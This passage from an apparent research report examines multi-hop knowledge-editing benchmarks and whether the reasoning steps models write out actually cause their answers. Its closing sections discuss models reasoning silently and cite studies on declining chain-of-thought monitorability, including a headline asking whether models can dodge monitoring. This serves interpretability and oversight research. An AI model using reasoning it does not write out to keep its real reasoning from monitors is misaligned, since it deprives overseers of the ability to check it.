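*DeepEdit* removed all 998 conflicting cases, leaving a benchmark called MQuAKE-2002. This also made the test easier in one respect, since the average question went from 3.0 hops to 2.7. Longer chains were more likely to be removed because they have more hops that another case's edit can disturb.

*MQuAKE* released its own correction, MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2, in September 2024. It resolves the conflicts between edited cases, but Zhong and colleagues found that 633 cases still had incomplete wording and 17 were duplicates. The new version has 729 four-hop cases, down from 1,000, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Yao and colleagues tested on both versions.

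Zhong and colleagues kept all 3,000 cases in their version, MQuAKE-Remastered. They had a language model rewrite the questions, and they hide conflicting edits one case at a time. When a model answers the Housemarque question, for example, a program removes the edit about Black Speech from the memory, which makes Shakespeare the right answer again. This works only for methods with an edit memory, because nobody can remove an edit from a model's weights for a single question. For methods that change weights, they made a separate subset of 6,334 cases without conflicts.

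They then rescored MeLLo and their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. These are final-answer accuracies with Vicuna-7B. The MQuAKE-CF-3K tests used the edits from 1,000 cases, and the MQuAKE-T tests used all the edits.

| Method | CF-3K, original | CF-3K, v2 | CF-3K, Remastered | T, original | T, Remastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.1% | 14.6% | 30.8% | 44.4% |
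| GWalk | 36.1% | 41.0% | 57.4% | 46.4% | 54.9% |

On MQuAKE-CF-3K, the repairs hardly changed MeLLo's score but raised GWalk's by 21 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faults distort the scores of strong methods most. That makes sense for conflicts between edited cases, since a method that misses most edits rarely loses a point for applying one correctly. But on MQuAKE-T, which has almost no such conflicts, MeLLo gained more than GWalk.

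Some of GWalk's gain comes from a problem that most published results don't have, because most other researchers test only edited cases. Zhong and colleagues also test cases that are meant to stay unedited, and edits from other cases can spoil those. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while an unedited case still expects his country to be in Asia.

Another experiment, using GWalk with Llama-3.1-8B, repaired one kind of fault at a time. With all 3,000 cases edited, resolving the conflicts raised accuracy from 39.6% to 71.4%, about the gain expected if GWalk had been failing nearly all of the 998 conflicted cases. Completing the wording alone raised it to 45.1%, but making every repair gave 71.5%, almost the same as resolving the conflicts alone. So missing wording seems to cause far fewer wrong answers than the count of 672 suggests. The results aren't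 entirely consistent, though. With 100 cases edited, resolving the conflicts raised accuracy from 38% to 70%, even though the audit found conflicts in only 14 of them.

The results on the 6,334-case subset also lend some support to Zhong and colleagues' doubt about PokeMQA, whose scope detector learned from edits much like those in the test. With Vicuna-7B and all edits loaded, PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the edited training cases correctly but only 3.3% of the edited test cases. The other methods also did better on the training cases, but by much less. MeLLo scored 7.7% on the training cases and 4.6% on the test cases, and GWalk scored 62.1% and 44.6%. A detector that depends this much on familiar edits would probably do worse on a benchmark with different relations.

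### Accepting more than one answer per hop

The simplest remedy for the false alarms is to accept several answers at each hop. Lists of aliases, such as those Yuan and colleagues took from Wikidata, let the check accept "Glasgow University". Relations with several true objects need sets of different entities, which Cheng and colleagues used in COMPKE's 11,924 questions. An edit in COMPKE replaces one set with another. One edit changes the filming locations of *Christine* from Los Angeles alone to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. The question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed, so the edit adds San Francisco to the original answer, Los Angeles.

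If A is the set of right answers before the edit, A′ the set after it, and M the set the model gives, COMPKE's two scores for a question are

share of new answers found = |M ∩ (A′ \ A)| ÷ |A′ \ A|,

share of old answers kept = |M ∩ A′ ∩ A| ÷ |A′ ∩ A|.

Neither score penalises wrong extra answers. One question asks which institutions both Ted Schroeder and Laurene Powell Jobs attended, and the right answer after the edit is the Wharton School. A small model edited with MEMIT answered "The Wharton School, University of Cambridge", repeating the edit's list of Schroeder's schools. It got full marks for the new answer without comparing the two people. Cheng and colleagues found that this repetition inflated MEMIT's scores on small models. Lowering the score for each wrong extra answer would help.

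Accepting a set of entities at each position of a path creates another problem, because each entity has to be correct for the one before it. Suppose a question asks where Apple's founder studied. Steve Jobs went to Reed College and Steve Wozniak to the University of California, Berkeley. A program that accepts either founder and then either college will also accept the false path from Wozniak to Reed College.

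### Checking the facts instead of the path

A validity test avoids this by checking each stated fact instead of comparing the path with a list. It needs a fact base D* that contains every fact that holds after the edits. A run passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Every triple it states is in D*.
2. The triples form a chain from the question's subject to the final answer, each starting from the object of the one before.
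3. The relations in the chain are the ones the question asks for, or together amount to them.

A merged hop needs an extra rule. A fact that combines relations r1 and r2 to lead from s to o counts as true if, for some entity x, both (s, r1, x) and (x, r2, o) are in D*. For "James Watt came from Europe", x is Great Britain.

This test accepts the runs that add England, merge two hops or name Wozniak. It still needs a list of aliases and a program that can handle phrases such as "James Watt, a Scottish engineer". Hop-Acc ignores relations, but this test checks them, so it rejects a run that reaches the University of Glasgow by claiming that Watt founded it.

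An example from *DeepEdit* shows why facts must form a chain as well as be true. The question is on which continent the writer of *1984* died. Under the edits, George Orwell died in Bucharest, Bucharest is in North America, Berlin is in Asia and Stephen King wrote *Harry Potter*. The model's reasoning consists of four statements: Orwell wrote *1984*, King wrote *Harry Potter*, Orwell died in Bucharest and Berlin is in Asia. The model then answers Asia. All four statements are true under the edits, but nothing connects Bucharest with Berlin. *DeepEdit* applies similar conditions while the model is answering, requiring neighbouring steps to be coherent and no step to contradict an edit.

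On the Housemarque question, with all edits loaded, the path match and the validity test give opposite verdicts:

| Hop | A model that applies every edit | In D*? | The gold path | In D*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Housemarque, headquarters location, Helsinki) | yes | (Housemarque, headquarters location, Helsinki) | yes |
| 2 | (Helsinki, official language, Black Speech) | yes, an edit | (Helsinki, official language, Finnish) | no, outdated |
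| 3 | (Black Speech, creator, J. R. R. Tolkien) | yes | (Finnish, creator, William Shakespeare) | yes, an edit |
| Path match | fails | | passes | |
| Validity test | passes | | fails | |

Here, the model that follows the gold path has missed an edit and used an outdated fact, which is the error Hop-Acc was designed to catch.

The validity test is harder to run. Nobody has a complete D*, and a triple missing from Wikidata may be false or merely unrecorded. The program also has to work out which relation each sentence expresses, which is harder than reading a name at the end of a line. A language model could do this, but it would introduce its own errors as a judge.

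The tester also has to decide which relations a question asks for. If they come from the benchmark's chain, a model that answers the Mohler question with Mohler's own religion still fails. That model passes if they come from the question's wording, but the case then no longer tests whether the model used the edited fact about Mohler's employer.

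## When correct written steps did not produce the answer

A model can write every entity on the gold path and still have reached its answer some other way. Suppose a prompt lists the edits for the WALL-E case and then asks the question. Only the edit about the University of Glasgow mentions a headquarters, Beijing, so the model could pick that as its answer. It could then write James Watt, University of Glasgow and Beijing because the prompt asks for steps. This response would pass both Hop-Acc and a validity test that looks up every stated fact.

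Calling a model's steps correct could mean that they are true, that they support the answer, or that they caused it. Steps support an answer if the answer follows from them, whether or not they are true. They caused the answer if the model would have answered differently after writing different steps. The last run below is the Orwell example from *DeepEdit*, and the others are made up.

| Run | Steps true? | Steps support the answer? | Steps caused the answer? | Passes Hop-Acc? |
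|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-E: James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing, each worked out from the one before | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| WALL-E: the same text, but the model picked Beijing first | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Messi: Barcelona, Europe, each worked out from the one before | no | yes | yes | no |
| Orwell: he died in Bucharest, Berlin is in Asia, so the answer is Asia | yes | no | unknown | no |

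The two WALL-E runs contain the same words, so a check of the text alone can't tell them apart. Hop-Acc tests whether the steps are true but ignores the relations in them. Its only test of whether the steps support the answer relies on the assumption that the right answer follows from the gold path. That assumption fails in the Albert Mohler case, where the question is about Mohler's own religion but the gold path goes through his employer's. Hop-Acc doesn't test whether the steps produced the answer.

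True steps that support the answer may be enough for a reader who only wants a sound argument for it. Whether the steps produced the answer matters to someone who corrects a step and expects the answer to change, or who uses the steps to predict what the model will do with the next question.

### Changing one written step

To test causation, a researcher can change a step and see whether the answer follows:

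1. Take a run with a right path and a right answer.
2. Replace one intermediate answer with another entity, and delete everything after it.
3. Work out which final answer the new entity leads to.
4. Let the model continue from the altered text, and compare its answer with the predicted one.

In the WALL-E run, the researcher might replace the University of Glasgow with the University of Tokyo. No edit concerns that university, so the predicted answer is Tokyo. If the model answers Tokyo, its answer depended on the employer in the text. If it still answers Beijing, it may have taken Beijing from the edit, or it may have reverted to Glasgow because Watt never worked in Tokyo. An unrelated answer, such as London, would mean the change had disrupted the model's reasoning.

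The new entity has to lead to a different answer. Replacing Arsenal with Barcelona in the Messi case would be useless, since the answer is Europe either way.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on two small open models. Each of their 250 problems listed facts about invented words and asked the model to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down every step. They kept only runs with the right layout and answer, 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. When they changed one entity in the written steps, the final answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 67.6% for Qwen3-1.7B.

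As a model processes a word, each layer computes a vector for it, and later words draw on these vectors. In another version of the experiment, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane left the text unchanged but replaced the vectors for the written entity with those from a run in which the model had written a different entity. Qwen3-4B's answer then changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same vectors at a random place in the text. The smaller model's answer changed as predicted in 54.8% of cases overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% on two-hop problems to 29.7% on six-hop ones, so its written steps had less influence on longer chains.

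Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how far the answer depends on the steps, because the model may just be rereading a transcript that is no longer consistent. This seems too quick, since rereading a step and following it is one way for the step to cause the answer. Swapping vectors also has limits. When they swapped the vectors of the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer should have changed nearly every time, but it changed in 83% of cases. That is about five points below the result for editing the text, so close to half of the 11-point gap between the two tests may come from swaps that failed.

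Models also rely more on their written steps when a task uses invented words, because they have no stored answer to use instead. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on tasks they could often answer without written steps. In one task, the model reads a short program, writes down the value of each variable line by line, and predicts the output. If a researcher changes a value in these notes, only one output fits the changed notes.

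To test support, Somov and colleagues first counted how often a model's answer fitted its own notes. Then they changed the notes and counted how often the answer fitted them both before and after the change. On three of the four benchmarks, the second score was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. On the programs, the score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16%, while that of the smallest Qwen model fell from 26% to 13%. A model that is good at code can probably compute the output directly from the program and ignore its notes. Size didn't have the same effect everywhere, though. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell only from 60% to 43%.

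Ignoring false notes isn't necessarily a fault. The program was still in the prompt, and a model that goes back to it will predict what the program really does. But the models were also slow to accept help. They followed a change that introduced an error more often than one that corrected their own error. (The second kind of change applied only to cases the model had got wrong, which were probably harder.)

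Most of the gap disappeared when the model had to pass its notes to an external tool that worked out the answer. Some of the editing methods work similarly. In KEDKG, a program inserts each answer into the next sub-question, so changing the University of Glasgow to the University of Tokyo changes both what the model is asked and which edits the search returns. The written steps very likely influence the final answer there. A model that sees all the edits at once and writes the whole chain in one go can much more easily base its answer on something other than the steps it writes.

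Reason-KE works in that freer way, and comparing it with a version trained to give only the answer roughly shows how much its written steps contribute. Without distractors, the answer-only version did almost as well as the full method, so few answers needed the steps. At the highest distractor level, it scored less than half as much as the full method, so many answers did need them. How much the steps matter can therefore vary greatly between tests, even with the same method and layout.

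### Swapping a step inside the model

A model that leaves a hop out of its written steps may still have computed it internally. Yao and colleagues looked for such unwritten steps in two-hop prompts, such as one asking for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They think the early layers compute the country, the middle layers pass it to the last word of the prompt, and the later layers use it to find the currency.

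To test this, they replaced the vector for France at the last word with one for China. If the later layers use that vector, the answer should become the renminbi. The answer changed as predicted in 85% of cases with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also changed the relation from "official currency" to "capital", which should have made the answer Paris. This worked in only about 56% and 55% of cases, respectively, so their account describes the entity better than the relation.

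The experiment shows that these models can use an intermediate entity that appears nowhere in their text. A missing written step is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use that fact. In the Buckcherry run, for example, the model may well have used the United States to get to Joe Biden.

Inserting China is a strong intervention that could override whatever had produced the original answer, so it doesn't show that the models usually find their answers this way. Yao and colleagues also tried to read the intermediate entity from the last word without changing anything. They found it in 68% of the questions that Llama answered correctly and 53% of those that Qwen answered correctly. In the rest, the model may have reached the answer another way, or the reading method may have missed the entity.

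On questions where the models knew both facts but couldn't combine them in any context, the entity appeared at the last word in under a fifth of cases. Copying it there from earlier in the prompt often repaired the answer, which is better evidence that the models use the unwritten step to reach the answer. This doesn't show whether the entity is up to date, since a model could just as well carry Andrew Stanton through its layers as James Watt.

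### Two routes to one answer

A model can also link the subject of a question directly with the answer. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct steps are to find that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, but the model might answer "the United States" simply because Johansson is American. Yao and colleagues removed questions with shortcuts like this before they sorted the models' successes and failures, so their results are less informative about questions where a shortcut is available.

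A model can use a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas that helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route. When both routes lead to Austin, blocking one may leave the answer unchanged, so a causal test can miss a step that the model used.

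Editing the intermediate fact can show whether a model reasons through it or relies on a direct association with the old answer, because the edit leaves that association in place. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues took questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could answer even with the first relation left out, and edited the first fact. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to another country, a model that merely associates the tower with Paris will still answer Paris when asked for the capital of the country where the tower is. The model gave the new answer in about 65% of cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that it was reasoning through the intermediate entity, which is fair for those cases. The other 35% could be due to associations or to edits that didn't fully work.

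### Facts stored in the wrong layer

If unwritten hops happen in order, from early layers to late ones, the layer where an edit is stored should matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests this with ROME on the small model GPT-J by writing the same edits into different layers and prompting the model to answer without written steps. The table shows how often the model recalled the edited fact when asked about it alone, and how often it answered the two-hop question correctly. The ratio, calculated for this report, is the second figure divided by the first.

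| Edited layer | First hop edited: recalled alone | Two-hop question right | Ratio | Second hop edited: recalled alone | Two-hop question right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 31% | 79.7% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 25% | 72.1% | 6.7% | 9% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 20% | 52.6% | 8.9% | 17% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 10% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 36% |

The ratios move in opposite directions, with first-hop edits working best in an early layer and second-hop edits in a late one. The experimenters' explanation is that the model has to find the intermediate entity before it can look up anything about it. If the second fact is stored in layer 5 but the entity only emerges in layer 10, the model has already passed the layer it needs. A direct association between the question's subject and the answer wouldn't produce this pattern.

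Once the model has written down "University of Glasgow", it processes the name from the first layer again, so it can use an edit in an early layer that was otherwise inaccessible. A written step can therefore cause an answer that the same model couldn't have reached without writing the step down.

Another cause of the low scores is that, after an edit to the first hop, the model often gave the intermediate entity as its final answer. With the edit in layer 5, it gave 85 right answers, which rose to 121 when the experimenters excluded the intermediate entity from its possible answers.

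Copying each edit into six layers raised average accuracy on the two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But on a separate test of whether edits leave similar subjects alone, the score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

### Answers without written steps

Early evidence that models can do multi-hop reasoning without writing out the steps was mixed. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They found substantial evidence that models internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they used this to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second.

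*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test in which models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts, so they couldn't answer from associations in earlier training text. Without written steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This suggests that a question with two edited hops in a row would be especially hard to answer without written steps, because an edit to a model's weights is also an invented fact.

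Newer models do much better on facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. One asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium's atomic number is 34, the 34th state is Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly without written steps. Overall, it answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

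The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered its score, or some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected and raised it.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and 46% without them. On three-hop questions, the numbers raised its score from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the subjects of the questions, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation they allowed. When a model does better after writing out its steps, some of the improvement may likewise come from extra computation rather than the steps' content. Comparing scores with and without steps mixes these two effects, but changing a step tests the effect of its content.

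The models of late 2026 can do still more without writing out their steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested had managed problems of about 6 minutes. These problems are not chains of facts, but a person who knows the facts needs far less than 40 minutes to answer a three-hop question.

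The ability to reason without written steps seems to come with general improvement in models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links gains in this ability to lower perplexity, meaning more accurate text prediction, and to some changes in network design. Developers have good reason to keep lowering perplexity, so models will probably need written steps for fewer and fewer questions.

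A model that answers the WALL-E question with the single word "Beijing" fails Hop-Acc regardless of how it reached the answer, because it names neither James Watt nor the University of Glasgow. A researcher can require the model to write out its steps, and a strong model will probably write them correctly. But the less a model needs those steps, the less they reveal about where its answer came from, even when they are correct. Swapping vectors inside the model could help identify the source, but outside researchers don't have the necessary access to GPT-6 Astra's internals.
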